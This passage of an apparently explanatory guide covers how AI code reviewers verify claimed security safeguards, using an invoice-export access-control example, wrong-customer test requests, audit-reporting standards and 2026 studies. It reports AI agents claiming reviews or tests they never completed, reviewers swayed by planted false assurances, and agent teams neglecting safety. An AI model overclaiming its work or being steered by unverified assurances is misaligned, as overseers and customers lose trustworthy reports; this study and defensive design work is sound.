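A separate check roughly doubles the number of calls to the model, while a sentence telling the reviewer to distrust the notes adds almost no computation. The evidence that such wording helps is mixed. When Liu and Gao changed the label on each assurance from "holds here" to "to verify: the tool reports", deepseek-chat found 16 of the 83 flaws that it had previously missed, and missed only one that it had previously found. On new functions it gained ten and lost five, which could easily be chance.

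The researchers had chosen the rewording as the best of four remedies on the same functions they used to measure it, so some of its apparent success was probably luck. The false assurances had also done less damage on the new functions, which left less to repair. After this failure, the researchers compared the remaining remedies on the trial set and ran the winner once on 300 new pairs, with the analysis fixed beforehand. The winner, the separate check, passed that test for deepseek-chat. It caught 23 flaws that had been missed without it and missed six that had been caught, and its accuracy with true notes did not change. For qwen-plus, the gain was half as large and not statistically significant, so builders should measure the effect on the model they use.

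A reviewer told to be sceptical while it looks for flaws anywhere in the function must decide at every note whether to stop and check. It can repeat the note, call it confirmed and move on, and the skipped check is hard to detect. If checking claims is a separate step, the reviewer has nothing else to do and must return a status and a quotation for every claim. A simple program can then find any claim that has no answer.

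One of the failed remedies supports this explanation. Liu and Gao printed the cited line of code beside each note, so a note falsely describing a check might appear next to a line that plainly contained none. This did not help, because the model didn't use the contradiction until a separate step required it to compare the note with the code.

Instructions may work better in other settings. *The Follow-Up Effect* (2026) looks at AI models that approve or deny requests based on written records, and at what happens when a customer claims a document or fact that the records lack. It reports that short prompt changes reduce the problem. But the researchers tested these changes only against a fixed set of messages, and people can reword a message that fails. A sceptical instruction is worth adding, as long as the review doesn't depend on it.

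### Return the results, including the false claims

Liu and Gao gave the reviewer the confirmed notes, marked the unclear ones, and listed the refuted ones under a heading that marked them as contradicted by the code. Leaving out the refuted notes was less effective. It removed a bad reason to pass the code, but it also removed the information that somebody expected a check at that spot and the check isn't there.

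That information may explain why the remedy worked so well. On the new functions, deepseek-chat found 54% of the flaws when given false assurances, about 60% when given true notes, and 66% when a separate check had refuted the false assurances. It did better with refuted assurances than with true notes, probably because each false assurance concerned the operation that contained the flaw. In ordinary reviews, a refuted claim will not always point to a vulnerability, but it is a good reason to look for one there.

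For the invoice export, the reviewer might receive this entry: "Claimed: the gateway keeps each customer's data separate on all routes. Contradicted: the gateway's access rule checks only whether the caller is logged in." If the checker could not see the gateway, the entry would read "not confirmed" and list the missing evidence.

Developers often answer a finding with a new claim, such as that the database team added owner filtering last week. According to *The Follow-Up Effect*, AI reviewers can be more willing to approve a request when an unverified claim arrives separately than when it is part of a fresh request. The developer's reply should therefore go onto the list and through the same separate check, not straight into the conversation with the reviewer.

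### Run the wrong-customer request

A missing access check causes no crash or error message, as *Repairing Broken Access Control in Web Applications with LLMs* (2026) points out, so the tester has to define in advance what counts as failure. For the invoice export, the tester creates customers A and B in a test copy of the system and gives each an invoice containing a unique phrase, such as "heron-4471" for A and "otter-8820" for B. The test then consists of four requests.

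| Request | Result if all is well | What another result would mean |
|---|---|---|
| A exports A's invoice | A PDF containing "heron-4471" | The export is broken, or the tester can't read the phrase |
| B exports B's invoice | A PDF containing "otter-8820" | B can't export anything, so a refusal to B shows nothing |
| B exports A's invoice | A response without "heron-4471" | If the phrase appears, the safeguard has failed |
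| B exports A's invoice, with the ownership check switched off | A PDF containing "heron-4471" | Something other than the check is blocking B |

The phrases matter because the response code can mislead. *AuthProbe* (2026) explains that some systems report success and return a generic page when they deny a request, so a tester has to confirm that the response contains the other customer's data. Text in a PDF is usually compressed, so the tester should extract it before searching for the phrases.

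*AuthProbe* runs this kind of test automatically with several identities. It uses the lists the system shows each user to infer who may read an item, so if an invoice appears in B's own list, it treats B as entitled to it. This avoids false alarms about a parent company that may see its subsidiary's invoices. But if the list has the same flaw as the export, the tool could classify a leak as permitted access. Testing with two new, unconnected accounts avoids that problem.

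The requests for the customers' own invoices also guard against bad repairs. *Repairing Broken Access Control in Web Applications with LLMs* found that many AI-written fixes passed the security test by breaking legitimate functions, and that some denied everyone access.

Switching the check off shows whether the test can detect that the check is missing, which the request with no login can't show. The vendor's current system has no check to switch off, and a tester who asked for the setting would soon find that out. The step becomes useful once the vendor has repaired the gateway and the system refuses the wrong-customer request.

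In the earlier arithmetic, a system without a working check still refused the request 5% of the time for other reasons, so a refusal raised the chance that the check works from 79% to 98.7%. If the two extra kinds of request reduce that 5% to 1%, a refusal raises the chance to 99.7%. That is enough for this one export, but not for a gateway that fifty functions rely on.

On a test copy, the tester can also cut the connection to the owner database and see whether the gateway then lets B through. But the copy may run a different version or settings from the live system, so the tester should compare the two. With permission, the tester could also repeat the wrong-customer request on the live system, using two test accounts that belong to the vendor.

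### Permission and a safe place to test

An AI reviewer that can send requests can do damage, so whoever is responsible for the system should first approve in writing the accounts, the routes, the time and the number of requests. An engineer's remark in the architecture note that "testing is welcome" doesn't count as approval, since it is another unverified claim. If the gateway belongs to a cloud provider, the vendor may also need the provider's permission.

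The reviewer's credentials should work only for the test accounts. Then a mistake in an invoice number can expose a real customer's data only if the flaw under test exists. Because of that risk, a tester on the live system should request only the invoice created for the test, stop as soon as its phrase appears in the wrong response, and never try neighbouring numbers to see how far the problem extends. Nobody should switch off a safeguard on the live system.

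Tests that change data need more care than tests that read it. One flaw that Chen and colleagues found in real software let anyone change another customer's order without logging in, just by supplying the order number. An attacker could replace the billing and shipping addresses and move the order through checkout. The researchers demonstrated the flaw on machines they controlled, accessed no user data, and did not probe any live service. A test like this can also spoil the next one, which may depend on the altered order, so the tester should restore the copy between tests.

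If the reviewer lacks permission or a test copy, it can still write the requests for an engineer to run and list the expected results. The engineer should save the actual responses.

### When somebody offers a proof

A proof can cover every possible input, whereas a test covers only the inputs someone tried. Proofs about software used to take experts years, but AI has greatly reduced the work. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes work with the company Theorem in which Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. The researchers started from existing fuzz tests, which feed a program many unusual inputs to see whether it crashes. They restated each test's expected result as a mathematical property, Claude wrote the proofs, and the proof checker Rocq verified them.

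According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the proofs cover 239 starting points in those libraries. They show that each test program exits normally, without a crash, memory error or failed assertion, on any input under 64 megabytes. They apply to single-threaded programs for RISC-V processors with a fixed amount of memory, and they rely on a mathematical model of how Linux behaves. They don't rule out other kinds of bug.

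These are strong results, and a reader can rerun the checker without trusting Claude. But the vendor could prove the same property of its export function and still have the hole, because the function exits normally even when it gives A's invoice to B's user. This is a logic bug, which means the software breaks an implicit rule about how it should work. Such bugs rarely trigger the failures that automated tools detect, according to Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026).

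To prove that the export is safe, somebody would first have to write down the rule that the system returns an invoice only to a caller who belongs to the customer that owns it. The proof would then have to cover every component that enforces the rule, and the vendor would still have to confirm that it runs the version and settings the proof covers.

"Formally verified" therefore goes on the list like any other claim. Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, is optimistic about the technique but notes that people use the phrase to mean many different things. The reviewer should find out which property the proof establishes, for which code, and under what assumptions. Within those assumptions, a proof of the right property is better evidence than any number of wrong-customer requests.

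### Decide on the evidence as well as the verdict

An AI reviewer can block a dangerous change for the wrong reason. Chen and colleagues built a test collection, MALPR-Bench, to measure how often this happens. It contains 89 proposed changes with a known flaw and 50 safe ones, from 44 projects. The researchers score separately whether a reviewer blocks the change, identifies the flaw, and supports its explanation with the right code.

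PRGuard, running on DeepSeek's V4-Pro, and CodeRabbit, a widely used commercial reviewer, both reviewed 31 of the flawed changes. In 14 of these, the flaw was a missing check or other protection. Both systems blocked nine of the 14, but PRGuard identified the missing protection in all nine and CodeRabbit in only three.

One of the changes resembles the invoice export. A new route let users resume a saved run of an automated process. The route checked that the user had access to the project named in the web address, but the code that fetched the run never checked that the run belonged to that project. A user in one project could open another project's conversation. CodeRabbit blocked the change because of an unrelated problem with how the browser displayed secrets. A developer who fixed only that problem and resubmitted would have left the access flaw in place.

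The comparison favours PRGuard, because an earlier run of PRGuard on a different model had found 12 of the 31 flaws in the first place. Separating those 12 from the rest changes the picture:

| Source of the flawed changes | Number | CodeRabbit: blocked / identified | PRGuard: blocked / identified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project histories | 19 | 14 / 12 | 12 / 12 |
| Found earlier by PRGuard | 12 | 10 / 4 | 10 / 10 |

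On the 19 changes that PRGuard had not selected, the two systems found the same number of flaws, and CodeRabbit supplied the right evidence more often (12 times, versus 10 for PRGuard). So the study is good evidence that a system can reach a correct verdict from a wrong diagnosis, but much weaker evidence that PRGuard's design solves this problem.

Parts of the design are still sensible. PRGuard proposes possible flaws in one step and tests them against the code in another. A fixed rule then blocks the change if a flaw is established, produces a comment if a flaw is incompletely supported, and otherwise passes the change. This prevents the model from approving a change after establishing a serious flaw. PRGuard still blocked four of the 50 safe changes when running on DeepSeek and five on GPT-5.5. In repeated runs, whether it blocked a change varied in up to a quarter of cases, so one run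 is a weak basis for an important decision.

In *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* (2026), a prompt that asked for a verdict, explanations and fixes caused more false alarms than one that asked only for a verdict. If one function in ten were faulty, between 35% and 59% of the rejections under the longer prompt would concern correct code, depending on how the researchers labelled the functions. The study used short, self-contained functions, so the rates may differ elsewhere. But without an explanation a developer has nothing to check, so it is better to keep asking for one and to check the reported fault before blocking the change.

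To show that a check is missing, the reviewer needs evidence that the request reaches the data unchecked and that the system requires a check there. For example, the vendor's function for viewing an invoice might compare owners, which would be strong evidence that the export should too. In this case the reviewer should block the change because it has the gateway's login rule, the function with no lookup and the response containing "heron-4471".

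### Give one agent the whole question

A builder might divide this work among several AI agents, with one reading the export function, another the gateway and a third the attestation. Each could do its part well and leave the ownership question to the others. Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) observed something similar in *Aligning AI Teams*, when they asked AI agents to build a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis. The agents had one goal for catching cases and another for limiting costs, and could not meet both. In the teams, a manager agent divided the programming among eight others.

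With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the teams' programs caught 59 percentage points fewer of the sepsis cases than a single agent's programs did. The gap was about 35 points for two other Claude models and five points or less for the remaining two. Agents in teams ran the finished program on real data less often, noticed the missed patients less often, and were less likely to try to fix the problem when they noticed it. Those three behaviours statistically accounted for 84% of the average gap. On another task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, the gaps were smaller and these behaviours explained them less well.

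Having agents review each other's work did not reliably help, even when their instructions told them to consider the safety of the whole system. Putting one agent in charge of safety, with authority to change any part of the program, helped more. The most reliable arrangement also included a written safety specification from the manager.

All the agents were Claude models building software, not auditing it. But separate checks leave the same gap, because the reviewer may assume that the checker examined the gateway when the checker reported only on the file it received. The builder should therefore make one agent responsible for determining whether one customer can get another's invoice, and give it authority to request evidence, order the live test and hold up the change. The specification can be the six statements about the ownership check, with space beside each for the evidence.

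## Writing the finding when a safeguard cannot be confirmed

The agent responsible for the ownership question will sometimes have to report with some of the spaces beside the six statements still empty. Suppose it can read the export function, the engineers' note and the SOC 2 report, but has no test accounts and no access to the gateway. If its form offers only "safe" and "defective", either answer is a claim about a component the agent hasn't seen. The earlier estimate gave the check a 79% chance of working, so in a hundred reviews like this one, always writing "safe" would approve about 21 real holes, and always writing "defective" would report about 79 that don't exist. The developer also wouldn't learn from either verdict that one request would settle the matter.

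Chen and colleagues gave the AI reviewer CodeRabbit 31 flawed changes, and it did worse when the evidence of the flaw lay outside the changed files. It identified the flaw in 16 of the 24 changes where the changed files contained enough evidence to establish it, and in none of the seven where the evidence lay in other files. Seven cases are few, and the researchers don't conclude that the location of the evidence alone explains the failures.

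### Four statuses

A reviewer can avoid the forced choice by giving each claim one of four statuses.

| Status | What it requires | What the reviewer does next |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmed | Evidence about this exact statement and the running version, as strong as the stakes demand | Records the evidence, version and date, and checks again when the safeguard changes |
| Contradicted | A reliable observation that the safeguard is absent or fails | Reports a defect and rechecks other claims from the same source |
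| Asserted, not verified | A claim, with nothing that confirms or refutes it | Names the missing evidence and the test, and finds someone who can run it |
| Outside the review | A written scope that leaves the matter out, and a verdict that doesn't depend on it | States the exclusion, so that nobody mistakes silence for approval |

One safeguard can have several statuses at once. Suppose the vendor repairs the gateway, and it now refuses customer B's request for customer A's invoice. The reviewer can mark the claim "it checks ownership and not only login" as confirmed for the export route, but still doesn't know whether the check works on other routes. Nobody has claimed that the gateway refuses requests when its owner database is down, so the reviewer lists whether it does as an open question.

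"Outside the review" is the easiest status to misuse. A reviewer could apply it to the gateway because the gateway's code is in another repository, although the export is safe only if the gateway checks ownership. PCAOB's *AS 3105*, the US standard on audit reports that depart from a clean opinion, sets limits on similar exclusions. An auditor may agree to report on a company's balance sheet alone, and this doesn't restrict the audit's scope if the auditor has full access to the information behind the balance sheet. A company may also label a note to its accounts "unaudited", but only if the accounts are fair without it. By the same reasoning, a review of the export function can leave out disk encryption on the vendor's laptops but not the gateway's ownership check.

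### How auditors report missing evidence

Under PCAOB's *AS 3101*, an auditor who finds no errors can give a clean, or "unqualified", opinion only after carrying out the audit to the required standards. An auditor who can't give a clean opinion issues one of three other kinds of report, which are also in the international standard, *ISA 705 Revised*. In a qualified opinion, the auditor finds the accounts fair except for a stated matter. In an adverse opinion, the auditor finds that they are not fair. In a disclaimer, the auditor gives no opinion.

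The equivalents in the table are only rough, because an audit opinion covers a company's accounts as a whole, while a NIST finding covers one determination statement.

| Situation | Financial auditor | NIST assessor | Status of the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enough evidence, no serious fault | Unqualified opinion | Satisfied | Confirmed |
| A serious fault, limited in extent | Qualified opinion | Other than satisfied | Contradicted |
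| A serious fault that undermines the whole | Adverse opinion | Other than satisfied | Contradicted |
| A limited gap in the evidence | Qualified opinion | Other than satisfied | Asserted, not verified |
| A gap too large to form an opinion | Disclaimer | Other than satisfied | Asserted, not verified |

NIST's two findings, "satisfied" and "other than satisfied," prevent an assessor from approving a safeguard just because there is no evidence against it. But a developer who receives "other than satisfied" needs the assessor's explanation to know whether to repair the gateway or send its settings.

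When financial auditors can't get evidence, they choose between a qualified opinion and a disclaimer based on how important the missing work was and how much of the accounts it could affect. If an AI auditor were reviewing all fifty functions behind the gateway but couldn't see the gateway itself, it would be justified in issuing something close to a disclaimer.

The PCAOB also regulates the wording. When evidence is missing, the exception must be about the possible effects on the accounts. An auditor may not write "except for the above-mentioned limitation on the scope of our audit". For the invoice export, "approved, except that the gateway was not available for review" has the same fault, and a reader could take it for a remark about paperwork. A better finding gives the possible effect: "Customers may be able to download each other's invoices, because nobody has confirmed that the gateway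 compares owners."

An auditor who has found a serious error may not disclaim an opinion instead of reporting the error. Likewise, a reviewer that has downloaded another customer's invoice can't soften the result to "could not verify".

Financial auditors who issue a disclaimer should not list the procedures they performed, because the list may overshadow the disclaimer. This rule suits code review less well, since a developer needs the list to know what remains to be done. But an AI reviewer can easily produce a page of completed checks, which could overshadow what it was unable to confirm, so the report should state what is unconfirmed before listing the checks.

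### The invoice finding, written three ways

An over-trusting reviewer might write:

> Access control: pass. The gateway keeps customers' data apart on all routes, so the export function needs no ownership check of its own. Verified against the architecture documentation.

The reviewer has reported the engineers' claim as a fact about the gateway. It wrote "verified" after only reading the note, and someone who sees this finding on a dashboard has no way to know that.

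An over-alarmed reviewer might write:

> Critical: any logged-in customer can download every other customer's invoices. The system has no ownership check.

This happens to be true of the vendor's system, but the reviewer doesn't know that. It has seen only one function and would have written the same thing about a system whose gateway works. The finding also leaves out the note, so a developer who has read the note will probably assume the reviewer missed it and close the finding.

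A sound finding takes more words:

| Part | Text |
|---|---|
| Status | Ownership check on invoice export: asserted, not verified. |
| What the code lacks | The export function loads an invoice by its number and returns a PDF. It never compares the invoice's owner with the caller, so it is safe only if another component does. |
| The claim and its source | In the architecture note, the vendor's engineers state that the gateway keeps customers' data apart on all routes. The note is older than this route and describes no lookup of owners. |
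| Examined | The export function, the architecture note, and the SOC 2 report for the year to 30 June, in which the only gateway test concerned login. |
| Not examined | The gateway's code and live settings, and any access rules in the database. |
| If the claim is false | Any logged-in customer who enters another customer's invoice number receives that invoice. |
| Test that would settle it | In a test copy that matches the live system, log in as customer B and request customer A's invoice. The response must not contain it. |
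| Decision | Do not release the export until the gateway team has run the test and attached the responses. |

The second row can still be correct if the gateway works, because it concerns only code the reviewer has read. The "if false" row gives the developer a reason to spend time on the test. Chen and colleagues count a flaw as identified only when the description gives similar detail, including the behaviour affected, the missing condition and the consequence. They don't accept "authorization issue", which would leave the maintainer guessing what to change.

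The last rows are short because details of the test, such as the control requests, can go in an attachment. After the test, the reviewer should rewrite the finding rather than add a note at the bottom. For the vendor's system, the status would become "contradicted", followed by the version, the date, and the fact that customer B received a PDF containing customer A's phrase.

### Wording

These findings differ mainly in a few verbs. "The engineers state that the gateway separates customers' data" is true even if the gateway does not separate it. Without "the engineers state that", the finding could be false. Anyone who shortens the finding for a summary should keep the source, since those words are most likely to be dropped there.

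The reviewer should write "verified" only for what it, or someone it names, has tested, and "read" for what it has only read. For a minor safeguard such as the hourly export limit, reading the live setting may be enough for the status "confirmed", and the finding can then say "confirmed by reading the live settings on 3 December".

A reviewer who finds no safeguard should state where they looked. A reader can repeat the search behind "No ownership check in the export function or the functions it calls", whereas "No ownership check" alone is a claim about the whole system.

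Vague qualifiers are a poor substitute for stating a safeguard's status. The PCAOB bans "subject to" from qualified opinions because the phrase is not clear or forceful enough, and requires the word "except" or "exception" instead. The finding "Access control appears adequate, subject to gateway configuration" would fail the same test, and a busy developer will read it as a pass.

### Checks that AI agents report but did not run

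Careful wording doesn't help if the reviewer writes "tested" when it never ran the test. Several studies from autumn 2026 found that AI agents often do something like this.

The study closest to auditing is *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026), which gave agents sets of files to review, some with planted defects. In 67.9% of runs, the agent left at least one required file unread. Most of the reports on those incomplete runs were misleading, from 59% for the best model to 96% for the worst. The agent either claimed a complete review, which its own context contradicted, or didn't mention the gap. Agents that overclaimed were also more likely to miss planted defects than agents that had opened every file. These rates combine false statements with omissions, so they don't show how often an agent would falsely write "I read the gateway settings", but both mislead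 a reader who assumes that the agent read everything.

In *AgentSWE* (2026), coding agents built or improved other AI agents, and the researchers compared the coding agents' final reports with records of what they had done. The records contradicted nine reports that claimed the work was complete, but none of the 21 in which an agent admitted failing or only partly finishing. In four of the nine, the agent vouched for code that had never run in its final form. GPT-5.6 Sol, for instance, reported that its finished program produced the required output in both trial cases, but the finished file differed from every version it had run. So an AI reviewer's "not tested" probably deserves more trust than its "tested", although with only 21 admissions to check, the true rate of false ones could still be as high as about 13%.

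*Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) collects cases in which a user challenged an agent's report and the agent then admitted that a claim was wrong or unsupported. One agent reported fixing a database's setup, but its code discarded every command meant for the database. These cases can't show how common the problem is, because users don't challenge most reports. The paper also warns that another agent may rely on a false report. The agent reviewing the export function would do so if it accepted a second agent's false claim to have tested the gateway.

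A builder can prevent much of this by having a program, not the model, fill in the "examined" row. The program can copy the list of opened files and sent requests from the system's log, and reject the word "verified" where the log has no matching test. The same log would also expose files that the reviewer should have read but didn't.

*Beyond fabrication* (2026), on research papers written by AI agents, distinguishes numbers that no experiment produced from real numbers that an agent attached to the wrong experiment or measure. A reviewer could make the second mistake by testing the route for viewing an invoice, getting a refusal, and reporting it as a result for the export route. The program should therefore check that a request was sent and that the route, accounts and software version in the log exactly match those in the finding. The log still can't show why the reviewer reached its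 verdict, and a model's written reasons may omit what influenced its verdict.

### When readers cannot see the evidence

Sometimes the reviewer has seen the evidence but can't show it to anyone else. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, had this problem when it assessed how far AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. Anthropic could remove non-public information from the published assessment, but METR kept the right to disclose whether Anthropic had done so and whether any findings depended significantly on what was removed.

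METR opens its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) by disclosing that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. METR could still share its highest-level conclusions freely. It quotes Anthropic's reason for the redactions, to protect confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers, and includes a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. It adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

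By contrast, METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, stated that no redacted information was important to its conclusions, except where noted. Because METR discloses each time whether important information was redacted, readers can tell that they can check less of the November assessment and have to rely more on METR's competence and independence.

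This gap differs from the one in the invoice finding because METR saw the evidence and could form an opinion. If the vendor showed the reviewer the gateway's settings but forbade it to quote them, the reviewer could still mark a statement "confirmed". It would also need to say that readers can't see the settings, and explain who withheld them and why.

### Block, approve with a condition, or refer

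The status "asserted, not verified" does not settle whether the change goes in. If the change goes in untested, that status protects customers no better than "safe" would. Using the earlier figures, suppose that running the wrong-customer test counts as a loss of 2 instead of 1 when the reviewer passes it to an engineer. If the engineer always runs it, the average loss is about 3.1. If nobody runs it and the change goes in anyway, the loss is 21.3, the same as if the reviewer had believed the note.

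Reporting a defect without testing had an average loss of 3.9. Leaving the test to engineers does better only if they run it in about 96% of cases, or 37% if developers close half of the untested defect reports unread. Either way, making the release wait for the test is better than relying on someone to read the comment. In 37 test cases, Chen and colleagues reversed part of a real security fix, so the proposed change visibly removed a protection. Their system, running on GPT-5.5, named the flaw in all 37 reviews but blocked only 26 of the changes.

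The reviewer should block a change when it has contradicted the claim that a safeguard exists and the safeguard's failure would do serious harm. It should also block when such a safeguard is only asserted and a failure would be hard to undo. The invoice export is an example, because nobody can take back an invoice that a competitor has read. When the reviewer blocks a change, it should name the test that would lift the block.

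Conditional approval is suitable when the possible harm is small or the vendor can contain it. For the hourly export limit, the reviewer could approve the change and ask the gateway's owner to confirm the setting within a week. The vendor could also merge the invoice export but keep it switched off for customers, with a program that prevents anyone from switching it on until the test has passed. A condition that depends on somebody remembering it is much weaker, and should at least have a named owner and a date.

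Some cases need a person because more testing won't resolve them. The reviewer can't decide whether a parent company may read its subsidiary's invoices if the vendor has no rule about it. It also can't authorise a test on the live system. If it is refused access, for example because the gateway team could share its settings but won't, it should report the refusal to whoever ordered the review. The PCAOB treats restrictions imposed by the client more strictly than others, and an auditor whose client significantly limits the audit should ordinarily disclaim an opinion.

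That person may decide to release the export untested, perhaps because a large customer is waiting for it. The finding should then record who accepted the risk, when they accepted it, and when that acceptance expires. The status stays "asserted, not verified", because a manager's decision to accept the risk is not evidence that the gateway compares owners.
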